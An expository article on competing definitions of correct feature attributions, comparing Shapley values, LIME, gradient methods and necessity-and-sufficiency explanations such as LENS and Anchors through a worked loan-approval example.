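# What makes a feature attribution correct: competing formal definitions of ground truth

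## What a feature attribution reports, and why "correct" is unclear

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of machine-learning models. Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, the input x, and returns a single number, the prediction f(x), such as the probability that a patient has flu or the score that decides a loan application. Each entry in the input list is a feature. A feature attribution is a second list of the same length, with one score per feature, for one prediction. Roughly, a large positive score means that the feature raised the prediction, and a score near zero means that it had little effect. Researchers disagree about how to define these meanings exactly, and so about what would make a list of scores correct.

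People want such scores because many accurate models are too complicated to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example, a text classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but an attribution of one of its predictions to the words of the post put the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier relied on message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

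### Taking a feature away

Many attribution methods score a feature by comparing the actual prediction with what the model would have returned without that feature. A model built for ten inputs needs ten numbers, so these methods replace the missing value with one drawn from a reference distribution. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all the others take values from the reference distribution. It equals f(x) when S contains every feature, and the average prediction over the reference distribution when S is empty.

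A reference distribution can be marginal or conditional. The marginal kind supplies stand-ins without regard to the values that stay: if the input describes a 19-year-old and the method removes "years in current job", the stand-in may well be 30. The conditional kind draws stand-ins only from cases that share the values that stay, so a 19-year-old gets the job history of a 19-year-old. Write X for a random case from the data, R for the set of removed features, and a subscript for the part of a case that belongs to a set. Then

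$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_R)\,],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,].$$

Both formulas give the same number if the features are statistically independent, but real features seldom are. Some methods replace the distribution with a single reference input, such as an all-black image. In that case, v(S) is the model's output for an input that takes the features in S from the original input and the rest from the reference.

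### How the scores come about

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's joint winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the recipe is to add the features one at a time in some order, note how much v changes when feature i comes in, and average that change over all possible orders. With N for the set of all d features, this gives

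$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in v when i joins the set S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among explanations that add up one term per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements together. The scores plus the base value v(∅) must equal the prediction. A feature that is missing from the input must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays level whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

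The theorem takes the value function v as given and holds for every choice of v, so it does not settle which attribution is correct. Lundberg and Lee defined v with the conditional formula, then suggested treating the features as independent to make the computation manageable, which turns the conditional formula into the marginal one. As the title of *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests, each v has its own unique attribution.

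LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, explains a model's prediction about a text by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that only has to imitate the first one near that text. It makes variants of the text by deleting words at random and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original text and limiting how many words the formula can use. This formula is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful surrogate of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even near the text.

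Gradient methods need a differentiable model. The simplest, saliency, scores a feature by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a preprint that surveys the field, shows how this can mislead, using f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises from 0 to about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, and x is the only feature, but the curve has flattened by x = 1 and the slope there is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplying by the feature's change between the two. With 0 as the reference, it returns the full 0.993. Unlike saliency, however, it requires someone to choose a reference input.

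### A loan decision

Suppose a lender's model approves an application when income is adequate (I = 1) and the applicant has savings (S = 1) or a guarantor (G = 1). The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. One applicant has all three, and the model approves. In the reference distribution each feature is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the marginal and conditional formulas agree. (The letter S stands for savings here and for any set of features in v(S); the features below appear by name to keep the two apart.)

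When no features are kept, income is adequate half the time, and at least one of savings and a guarantor is present three quarters of the time, so the average approval rate is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Keeping only income raises the rate to 3/4. Keeping savings, a guarantor, or both, but not income, gives 1/2, because approval then depends only on income. Keeping income and either of the others gives 1.

Three features can enter in six orders. Income comes first in two of them and raises the rate from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 3/8. In the other four it comes after savings, the guarantor or both, and raises the rate from 1/2 to 1. Averaging over the six orders gives income a Shapley value of (2 × 3/8 + 4 × 1/2)/6 = 11/24. Savings add 1/8 in the two orders where they come first, 1/4 in the one order where they directly follow income, and nothing in the other three, where the guarantor has already entered.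 Their Shapley value is therefore (2 × 1/8 + 1/4)/6 = 1/12, and by symmetry the guarantor's is also 1/12. The starting rate and the three Shapley values add up to the model's output, as they should: 3/8 + 11/24 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1.

The arithmetic is right, but it is unclear whether 1/12 is the correct score for the savings. The guarantor would have secured the loan even if the applicant had no savings, so someone who wants to know whether the savings made the difference should be told "no", which suggests a score of zero. A bank clerk who knows only that the income is adequate would put the chance of approval at 3/4, and learning of the savings would raise it to 1, so zero is clearly wrong for the clerk. The figure of 1/12 averages over these situations and others, and it is hard to name anyone who would want that particular average. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution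 Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method computes some mathematical property of the model's function, and that the step from that property to a word like "importance" needs justification. They find no consensus on what "attribution" means.

### How much rides on the reference

The scores also depend on what replaces the removed features. The table shows the Shapley values for the same model and applicant under other references.

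| Reference for removed features | Base value | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| One applicant with none of the three | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| One applicant with adequate income only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and savings always go together, marginal | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Income and savings always go together, conditional | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

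Income scores highest when the comparison is with an applicant who has nothing, and zero when it is with an applicant who also earns enough. Both comparisons are sensible, and the scores in every row add up to 1.

The last two rows assume a different set of records, in which half the applicants have both adequate income and savings, the other half have neither, and half have a guarantor, independently of income and savings. The marginal formula includes people with adequate income but no savings, even though the records contain no such people, and the guarantor gets a little credit because having one would get them approved. The conditional formula excludes these people. Income and savings then share the credit equally, because each can be inferred from the other, and the guarantor gets none, even though guarantors are explicitly part of the approval rule.

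Researchers disagree about which row is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue from causal theory that the marginal formula captures what it means to drop a feature. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional formula, objects that the marginal formula relies on the model's output for implausible combinations absent from its training data, where that output has little practical relevance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. The table supports at least the premise of this last view, since the marginal row describes how the rule treats any conceivable applicant, while the conditional row describes what an observer of these records could infer.

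Sarpong and Commey turn this dependence into the organising idea of their survey. They use an even smaller example, f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Against the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. Against (1, 0) it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. They call this disagreement without error. Across the methods they review, they count five choices that settle what a score means:

- the value function
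- the reference
- the path along which a method adds up slopes
- the distribution of altered inputs on which a method such as LIME queries the model
- the rule by which some neural-network methods pass a fixed total backwards from the output to the inputs

A study that reports attributions without stating such choices has, in their words, reported "an underdetermined quantity". They propose a ten-item checklist for authors, which also covers seemingly minor choices, such as what counts as one feature. These can affect the scores. Merging savings and guarantor into a single feature, "has some security", lowers the score for income in the first row of the table from 11/24 to 7/16, although neither the rule nor the applicant has changed.

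Gradient methods require a further choice in the loan example. The rule covers only zeros and ones, so it has no slopes until we choose a formula that extends it to other values. The formula I × (S + G − SG) reproduces all eight decisions, and its slopes at the applicant are 1 for income and 0 for savings and for the guarantor. The formula I² × (S + G − SG) also reproduces all eight, but gives income a slope of 2.

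Sarpong and Commey claim that when two methods rest on different choices, a disagreement between them reflects the choices and not the model. That is a little too strong. In the second and third rows of the table, both reference applicants lack savings and a guarantor, and they differ only in income. If the model added up separate contributions, savings would score the same in both rows. They score 1/6 in one and 1/2 in the other, so the effect of savings in this model depends on income. Still, the main claim stands. "The attribution for this loan" does not identify a particular list of numbers until somebody states v and the reference. Stating them makes the list reproducible but does not settle whether it was the right list to compute.

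### Faithful to the model, plausible to a person

One seemingly obvious answer is that scores are correct if they reflect what the model actually did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that detects cancer in X-ray images, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps the time in a corner of each image. Patients at that centre have cancer more often, so the network may learn to look for the stamp. If it does, a heat map highlighting the tumour would convince a radiologist but misdescribe the network. A faithful map would highlight the corner, even though that would look wrong to the radiologist. Zhou and colleagues therefore hold that agreement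 with human judgement is evidence only of plausibility.

People may perform better with an explanation even if it is incorrect. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, trust those answers more, and make better decisions. Yet the highlights are worthless as statements about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve users' results. Someone who cares only about better decisions therefore has no reason to object to the random highlights.

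Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, and they traced the existing tests to a few assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The loan rule casts doubt on this. One program might check income, then savings, and look for a guarantor only if there are no savings. Another might check income, then the guarantor, and look at savings only if there is no guarantor. They agree on every applicant, so a method that looks only at outputs must give both the same scores. Yet for an applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, the first program never reads the guarantor field and the second never reads the savings field. Another assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false of savings and a guarantor because each can replace the other.

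Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable because any explanation shorter than the model loses information. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given task or region of inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can test it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

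### Four definitions of correctness

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that explanations are almost never unique, and that even four methods that all use gradients are based on different ideas of what an explanation is. The ground truth against which attributions are judged therefore has to come from a stated definition of correctness. The proposed formal definitions fall into four main groups.

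- Necessity and sufficiency: an attribution is correct if it picks out feature values that are enough to secure the prediction (a sufficient set), or features without whose present values the model would have predicted something else.
- Usefulness: an attribution is correct to the extent that it helps a particular recipient, who has something to decide, to decide it well.
- Functional dependence: a feature deserves a score if changing it alone can change the model's output, and deserves none otherwise.
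- Minimal approximation loss: the correct scores are the coefficients of whichever surrogate, out of a chosen family, stays closest to the model over a chosen set of inputs.

For all of these, it is also unclear whether the scores should describe the model or the data behind it. The choice matters especially for suppressor variables, which are independent of the outcome but improve the prediction when combined with another feature.

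The definitions disagree about the applicant's savings. The savings were not necessary for the approval, since the guarantor would have been enough in their place, but together with income they were sufficient. The model's function depends on savings because they decide the outcome for some applicants, though not for this one. Whether a score for savings is useful depends on who reads it. An applicant whose guarantor is about to withdraw, for example, has good reason to want one.

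## Necessary and sufficient features

Suppose the approved applicant asks the lender why she got the loan. The lender could tell her that adequate income and savings were together enough, whatever else was on her form, and that the model would have refused her without adequate income. Both answers are exact, and anyone with access to the model can check them, although neither contains a score. If correctness means necessity and sufficiency, such facts are the ground truth.

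### What is enough, and what would have to change

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, put both answers into logical form. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. While its features keep their values, the model returns the same prediction for every possible combination of the others, and no feature can leave the set without breaking that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can flip the prediction: some change to those features alone produces a different output. Write A for a set of features, Ā for all the others, and z for any input at all. Then

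$$A\ \text{is sufficient if}\ f(x_A,z_{\bar A})=f(x)\ \text{for every}\ z;\qquad A\ \text{can flip the prediction if}\ f(z_A,x_{\bar A})\neq f(x)\ \text{for some}\ z.$$

The loan example has two abductive explanations, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. It also has two contrastive explanations, {income} and {savings, guarantor}. The first is contrastive because removing income leads to a refusal. The second is contrastive because removing both the savings and the guarantor leads to a refusal, while removing either one alone does not.

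Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, meaning the minimal sets that share at least one feature with each of them, and vice versa. Each list therefore determines the other. They derive this from 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. If a set of fixed features misses some contrastive explanation entirely, all the features in that explanation are free to change and can flip the prediction, so the fixed set is not sufficient. If the fixed set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, the free features never include a complete one, so changing them cannot flip the prediction. For example, the minimal sets that hit both {income} and {savings, guarantor} are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, which are the two abductive explanations.

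This is useful in practice because a program that has found the explanations of one kind can compute the other kind from them. An example in the same paper shows that finding explanations by eye is less reliable. A textbook decision tree predicts that a reader will skip any long item, and will read any short item that starts a new thread or has a known author. The tree has the same form as the loan rule, with length in place of income. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} also guarantees "read". The mistake does not affect the theorem, and applying the theorem would have revealed it, because the contrastive explanations {length} and {thread, author} have two minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

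The applicant's income belongs to every sufficient set, and changing it alone can flip the decision, so it is a necessary feature. Savings belong to one of the two minimal sufficient sets, and changing them can flip the decision only if the guarantor changes too. A reader cannot infer savings' role from their Shapley value of 1/12.

The strongest argument for the definition is that it answers questions people ask. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that such sets directly show what is enough to justify a prediction and what must change to flip it. They cite studies in which people predicted a model's behaviour better with such explanations than with additive scores. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, say that explanations always involve a contrast, even if only implicitly. A loan applicant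 probably cares less about why her credit score has its precise value than about why it is below 700. The logical definitions also need no reference distribution, only the list of values each feature can take, so the applicant's sufficient sets stay the same under all the references, although her Shapley values changed.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats statements such as "if Alice's annual income had been $35,000, she would have got the loan" as a separate type of explanation, with its own axioms, because a contrastive explanation does not identify which values would have helped a refused applicant.

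For a model with a fixed list of features, at least one sufficient set always exists, because the complete input guarantees its own prediction. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for texts and molecules. In the paper, an explanation is a part of the input, such as a phrase, and it is sufficient only if every input containing that part has the same label. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole of the shorter review does not guarantee its label. The paper proves that sufficient explanations exist for every input of a task if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label. Nine of the ten molecular, protein, peptide and text data sets examined in the paper fail this condition. The result does not apply to the loan example or any other table with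 fixed columns.

### From guarantees to probabilities

Requiring a sufficient set of features to guarantee the prediction for all values of the remaining features can be too strict. If even one unrealistic combination of those values changes the prediction, the set has to grow, sometimes until it includes nearly every feature. The usual remedy is to require only that the prediction stays the same with high probability.

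Watson and colleagues developed a general version of this idea. Their starting point is what they call a basis, which has four parts:

- the model f, with a yes-or-no outcome
- the context, a probability distribution over the cases under comparison, which does the work of a reference distribution
- the factors, conditions that a case either meets or fails, such as "has savings" or "has savings and adequate income"
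- an ordering that records which factors the user prefers, for example those with fewer conditions

For a factor c and an outcome y, they define a probability of sufficiency (PS) and a probability of necessity (PN):

$$PS(c,y)=P\bigl(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\bigr),\qquad PN(c,y)=P\bigl(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\bigr).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases meeting the condition that also have the outcome. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with the outcome that also meet the condition. Watson and colleagues compare PS to the precision, and PN to the recall, of a classifier that predicts the outcome from the condition alone.

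In the loan example, let the context be all eight possible inputs, each equally likely. The model approves three of them: income and savings only, income and a guarantor only, and all three features.

| Factor | PS for approval | PN for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3/4 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Income and savings | 1 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1/3 |
| Income with savings, or income with a guarantor | 1 | 1 |

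Four inputs have adequate income and three of them are approved, so income has a PS of 3/4. Its PN is 1 because all the approved inputs have adequate income. Four inputs have savings and two of them are approved, so savings have a PS of 1/2. Their PN is 2/3 because two of the three approved inputs have savings. Adding conditions raises PS here but can lower PN, because fewer approved inputs meet them all. The last row treats the two abductive explanations as alternatives, and every approved input satisfies at least one of them.

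These figures should be compared with those for a feature the model ignores. If we added a fourth feature that the model ignores and set it by a coin toss, it would have a PS of 3/8, which is the overall approval rate, and a PN of 1/2. A condition that every case in the context meets has a PN of 1, even if it has nothing to do with the model. A PN of 2/3 for savings is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

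### Pearl's counterfactual necessity

In logic, "every approved applicant has savings" and "every applicant without savings gets refused" are equivalent, but their probabilistic versions differ. In the loan example, 2/3 of approved inputs have savings, while the model refuses 3/4 of inputs without savings. Watson and colleagues define PN as the first proportion.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, proposed a different kind of quantity in 2000. To find out whether savings were a necessary cause of approval, take the cases with savings that the model approved, remove the savings and nothing else, and count how many would then get refused. To find out whether savings are a sufficient cause, take the refused cases without savings, add them, and count the approvals. Write x for having savings, x′ for lacking them, y for approval and y′ for refusal. A subscript marks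 the value that the intervention imposes. Then

$$\mathrm{nec}(x,y)=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \mathrm{suf}(x,y)=P(y_{x}\mid x',y').$$

Two approved inputs have savings, and removing the savings leads to refusal only for the one without a guarantor, so savings have a probability of necessity, in Pearl's sense, of 1/2. Three refused inputs lack savings, and adding savings leads to approval only for the one with adequate income, so savings have a probability of sufficiency of 1/3. For income, the probability of necessity is 1 and the probability of sufficiency is 3/4.

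Watson and colleagues show that their framework can express both of Pearl's quantities if the context consists of edited cases. Half are approved applicants whose savings have been taken away, and half are refused applicants who have been given savings. If c means that an edited case has savings, Pearl's sufficiency is PS(c, approved) and his necessity is PS(not c, refused), the probability that taking the savings away is enough for a refusal. Pearl's necessity is therefore the sufficiency of the negated factor for the other outcome. He has no counterpart to PN, the probability that a case with a given outcome met the condition.

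Watson and colleagues count this as a gain in expressive power, and they object to Galhotra and colleagues, who call non-causal uses of necessity incorrect and misleading. Watson and colleagues are right that people use the word in both causal and non-causal senses. But if the applicant wants to know whether her approval depended on her savings, Pearl's counterfactual is closer to her question. Applied to her full record, it gives zero, because she would still have the guarantor without the savings. The PN of 2/3 describes approved applicants as a group.

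Both meanings are still in use. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions about time series, defines all its measures in Pearl's way. One of them is the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that adding a factor produces the outcome and removing the factor prevents it. Savings have a PNS of 1/4 because they determine the outcome only when income is adequate and there is no guarantor.

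Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, extend PNS to whole regions of inputs, such as "income above a certain line". They draw one input from inside the region and another, independently, from outside, and calculate how often the first has the outcome and the second lacks it. For savings this gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Because the draws are independent, the coin-toss feature that the model ignores scores 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, although its ordinary PNS is zero. High values are informative, but a positive value does not show that the model uses the feature.

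### How LENS searches

LENS, short for Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency, is Watson and colleagues' algorithm for finding the factors worth reporting. The user sets a threshold τ, such as 0.9. A factor is τ-minimal if its PS reaches τ and no preferable factor also reaches it. Suppose that the user prefers any set of conditions to the larger sets that contain it. The search then runs as follows:

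1. Draw a sample of cases from the context.
2. Arrange the factors so that no factor comes before one preferable to it.
3. Take the next factor, and skip it if a preferable one has already passed.
4. Otherwise estimate its PS as the share of sampled cases meeting it that have the outcome, and keep the factor if this share reaches τ.
5. When no factors remain, report the ones kept, along with their cumulative PN, the share of cases with the outcome that meet at least one of them.

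With τ = 0.9, the loan example reproduces the logical answer. No single feature passes. The sets {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} both pass with a PS of 1, {savings, guarantor} fails with a PS of 1/2, and the search skips the set of all three. The cumulative PN is 1. With τ = 0.7, however, income passes alone and the search skips every larger set containing it, so savings drops out of the explanation even though the model and the applicant are unchanged.

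Watson and colleagues prove that LENS returns all the τ-minimal factors and nothing else if the exact PS of every factor is available. This follows almost directly from the construction, because LENS applies the definition to each entry in a finite list. When PS has to be estimated from a sample, LENS uses a binomial test, a standard test for proportions, to decide whether a factor reaches τ. They also prove that, in this case, no other procedure with the same false positive rate finds more of the τ-minimal factors.

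The proof of the second theorem does not fully support its claim. The binomial test limits the risk of passing a factor whose PS is below τ. But if the test misses a small factor whose PS does reach τ, the search does not skip the larger factors that contain it. One of these can then pass because its PS is high enough, even though it is not minimal. The stated error rate does not cover this kind of false positive.

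### Tests against SHAP and Anchors

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 inputs from a German data set of credit applicants and 25 emails from a spam collection. They gave reference cases the original input's values for some of the features and measured how often the original prediction came back, which is the probability of sufficiency (PS). For every k from 1 to 9, the best LENS set of k features had a higher PS than the k features that SHAP ranked highest.

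LENS selects its sets by PS, which SHAP is not designed to maximize, so the result was more or less certain in advance. The experiment is still a useful warning against reading the top of a SHAP ranking as the set of reasons that secured a decision, since other sets of the same size had higher PS.

Anchors is a fairer comparison because it has nearly the same aim. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also built LIME, presented it in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is a rule, such as "education is high school or less", that holds for the input and almost guarantees the prediction. Its precision is the probability that an altered input still satisfying the rule gets the same prediction, which Watson and colleagues show is the same as the probability of sufficiency (PS). Its coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. *MAnchors* (2025) formally states the aim as choosing the rule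 with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches τ with probability at least 1 − δ. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text simplifies this by looking for the shortest rule, since short rules tend to cover more inputs.

On 100 of the German credit inputs, with τ at 0.9, the anchor missed the threshold in 14% of cases. The LENS factors never did, because LENS reports only factors that have already passed it. Anchors ran with its default δ of 0.1, which allows a miss rate of about 10%, so 14% is not far above the expected limit. Watson and colleagues concede in an appendix that a lower δ might have made Anchors perform as well, but defend using the default because most practitioners do. The real differences are that LENS returns several explanations instead of one and reports how much of the outcome they cover.

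*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) tests anchors against the stricter logical standard and classifies them as correct, redundant or incorrect. A rule that Anchors offers as 95% reliable can fail this test and still be 95% reliable. But a user who takes "changes to the other features do not matter" literally will sometimes be wrong.

Watson and colleagues also used LENS to explain a neural network's sentiment predictions for short film reviews. The network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. They found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive prediction, and that replacing any one of them flipped it. They used the word "plate" as the replacement because the network also rated the usual placeholder for unknown words as positive.

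A second review, "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", was classified as negative. Anchors needed six of its seven words to secure that prediction, while LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough on its own. LENS also found that replacing "choose" alone would flip the prediction. In the strict logical sense, these two LENS findings contradict each other, because if "even" guaranteed a negative rating, replacing "choose" could not change it. Both findings can hold because the sufficiency test puts a word into a reference text, while the necessity test replaces a word in the actual review. The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations does not carry over to probabilities when the two tests use different contexts.

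### Scoring other methods with counterfactuals

Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use necessity and sufficiency to judge existing attributions. They start from definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing it alone changes the prediction. It is an actual cause, a weaker notion, if changing it would change the prediction under some setting of the other features. They illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, which is the same as the loan rule with x₁ as income. The applicant's savings are not a but-for cause of her approval, but they are an actual cause, because they would decide it if she had no guarantor.

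Necessity and sufficiency can be measured on real models with programs that generate counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that receive a different prediction. A feature's necessity is how often the program finds a counterfactual example when it may change only that feature. Its sufficiency is how much the success rate drops when the program may change every feature except that one, compared with when it may change them all. Both measures assume that the features can vary independently.

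They ran two such programs on 200 test cases from each of three data sets on income and credit, and examined the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. On German credit data, none of these features reached a necessity of 50%, and many stayed below 30%. Changing the other features freely and together flipped almost every prediction. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the data sets. On the third, LendingClub, the lender's own loan grade dominated the rankings, but sufficiency was still below 20%.

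These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. German credit has 20 features, so the comparison is between a single feature and 17 others acting together. The necessity score is also divided by the number of different counterfactuals requested, which was as high as eight. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so it cannot score more than 1/8 when eight are requested. Income in the loan example would score 1/8, even though the approval depends on it completely. The low sufficiency scores are easier to accept, since one feature rarely guarantees a prediction alone, and none does in the loan example.

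Within the top three, features with higher attribution scores mostly had higher necessity. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues conclude that users should consult several kinds of explanation. In their case study of a hospital admission model with more than 200 features, LIME gave most weight to the patient's chief complaint, SHAP to demographic features, and the counterfactual method to triage features. Their measures are still used, for example in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026).

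### Requiring both at once

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), Bharti and colleagues look for one set of features that meets both criteria. They work with the value function v and a tolerance ε. A set A is ε-sufficient if keeping only its features leaves the expected output within ε of the prediction. It is ε-necessary if removing its features takes the expected output to within ε of the base value, so that the remaining features carry almost no information:

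$$|f(x)-v(A)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(sufficient)},\qquad |v(\bar A)-v(\varnothing)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(necessary)}.$$

They then choose the set, up to a given size, that minimises α times the first distance plus (1 − α) times the second. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α puts more emphasis on sufficiency and less on necessity. If the minimum is ε, the chosen set is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary, because neither term can exceed the total. In the loan example, with α at 1/2 and at most two features, {income, savings} and {income, guarantor} tie for the minimum, 1/16. Each is perfectly sufficient, but the one feature left out still lifts the approval rate from 3/8 to 1/2.

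Bharti and colleagues also prove that sufficient and necessary sets must share at least one feature if ε is less than half the distance between the prediction and the base value, and if adding features to the sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the sets shared no features, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact. The expected output would then have to lie within ε of both the prediction and the base value, which is impossible.

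Their medical experiment shows why someone might want both. They took a network that detects bleeding in brain scans and computed sufficient and necessary regions for scans it had classed as positive. The sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, because one is enough for a positive result, as with the savings and the guarantor. The necessary regions covered at least part of every haemorrhage, and sometimes covered all of them completely. A radiologist who saw only a sufficient region could miss a second bleed.

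"Necessary" has a different meaning again in this experiment. The definition requires only that the output return to its base value when the set is masked, so a set can be necessary without being able to flip the decision. Masking the necessary region lowered the network's output to about 0.64, its output for an average image, which would still count as a haemorrhage at a cut-off of one half. Conversely, taking away the applicant's income in the loan example flips her decision, but {income} is not perfectly necessary, because savings and a guarantor leave the expected approval rate at 1/2 rather than the base value of 3/8.

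Several established methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, found sufficient regions in the brain scans, but none found necessary ones. As with LENS, the methods built to optimise the criterion did best. The results suggest that areas left unmarked by an established method's heat map may still be relevant.

### Cost, context and rival answers

LENS has to go through every subset of the features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Watson and colleagues consider this "a feature, not a bug", since people cannot take in explanations with many parts. For large inputs, they recommend grouping features into a few meaningful units, as they did when they divided emails into about ten parts, such as sender, subject and first sentence. This reply is only partly convincing, because people's need for a short explanation does not make one easy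 to find, and one may not exist. Grouping can also remove the distinction at issue. If savings and a guarantor become a single feature, "has some security", the loan has only one abductive explanation, and no one can ask about savings separately.

Other methods share this difficulty with LENS. Checking whether a single set of features is strictly sufficient for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that finding a minimal set takes about one check per feature, and it speeds up the process by running the checks on a smaller network that merges neurons with similar behaviour.

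Defining sufficiency by probability adds a difficulty, because fixing another feature can lower the chance of the prediction. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who has savings but neither adequate income nor a guarantor. The chance of refusal is 5/8 with nothing fixed, and 1/2 with her savings fixed. A program therefore cannot discard features one at a time and stop when the probability would drop too low, because a much smaller set might still qualify. Bassan and colleagues report that finding even a minimal set, let alone the smallest, is NP-hard for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. They prove that the problem becomes manageable if the probability is averaged over all inputs, but that average describes the model's general behaviour rather than its decision about one applicant.

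PS and PN also depend on the context. If income and savings always go together in the records, as in the last rows of the earlier table of Shapley values, savings have a PS and PN of 1, just as income does. LENS would then report savings as a complete explanation, even though the rule refuses anyone who has savings without adequate income. Watson and colleagues reply that no method is immune to a badly specified model of the data, and that sampling from real records is reasonable when these are plentiful and representative. The context can also include causal knowledge. For a refused 23-year-old, with features treated as independent, LENS suggested changes such as a more highly skilled job or a shorter loan. When the context included assumed causal links between the features, LENS also listed being a year older by itself. They ran this example with a threshold of zero, so a listed change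 might work but need not work reliably.

The strict logical form avoids this dependence by counting every combination equally, including those that never occur. This is useful for auditing the rule, but a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features mattered among real applicants.

Finally, there may be several equally correct answers. Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal sets can grow almost as fast as the number of all subsets, even for explanations of a model's overall behaviour, so reporting all of them is accurate but not always practical. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) condenses them into one score per feature. For example, scoring each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it gives income 1 and savings and the guarantor 1/2 each. These scores don't show that savings and a guarantor can replace each other. A rule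 that required income and picked one of the other two at random could have produced the same scores.

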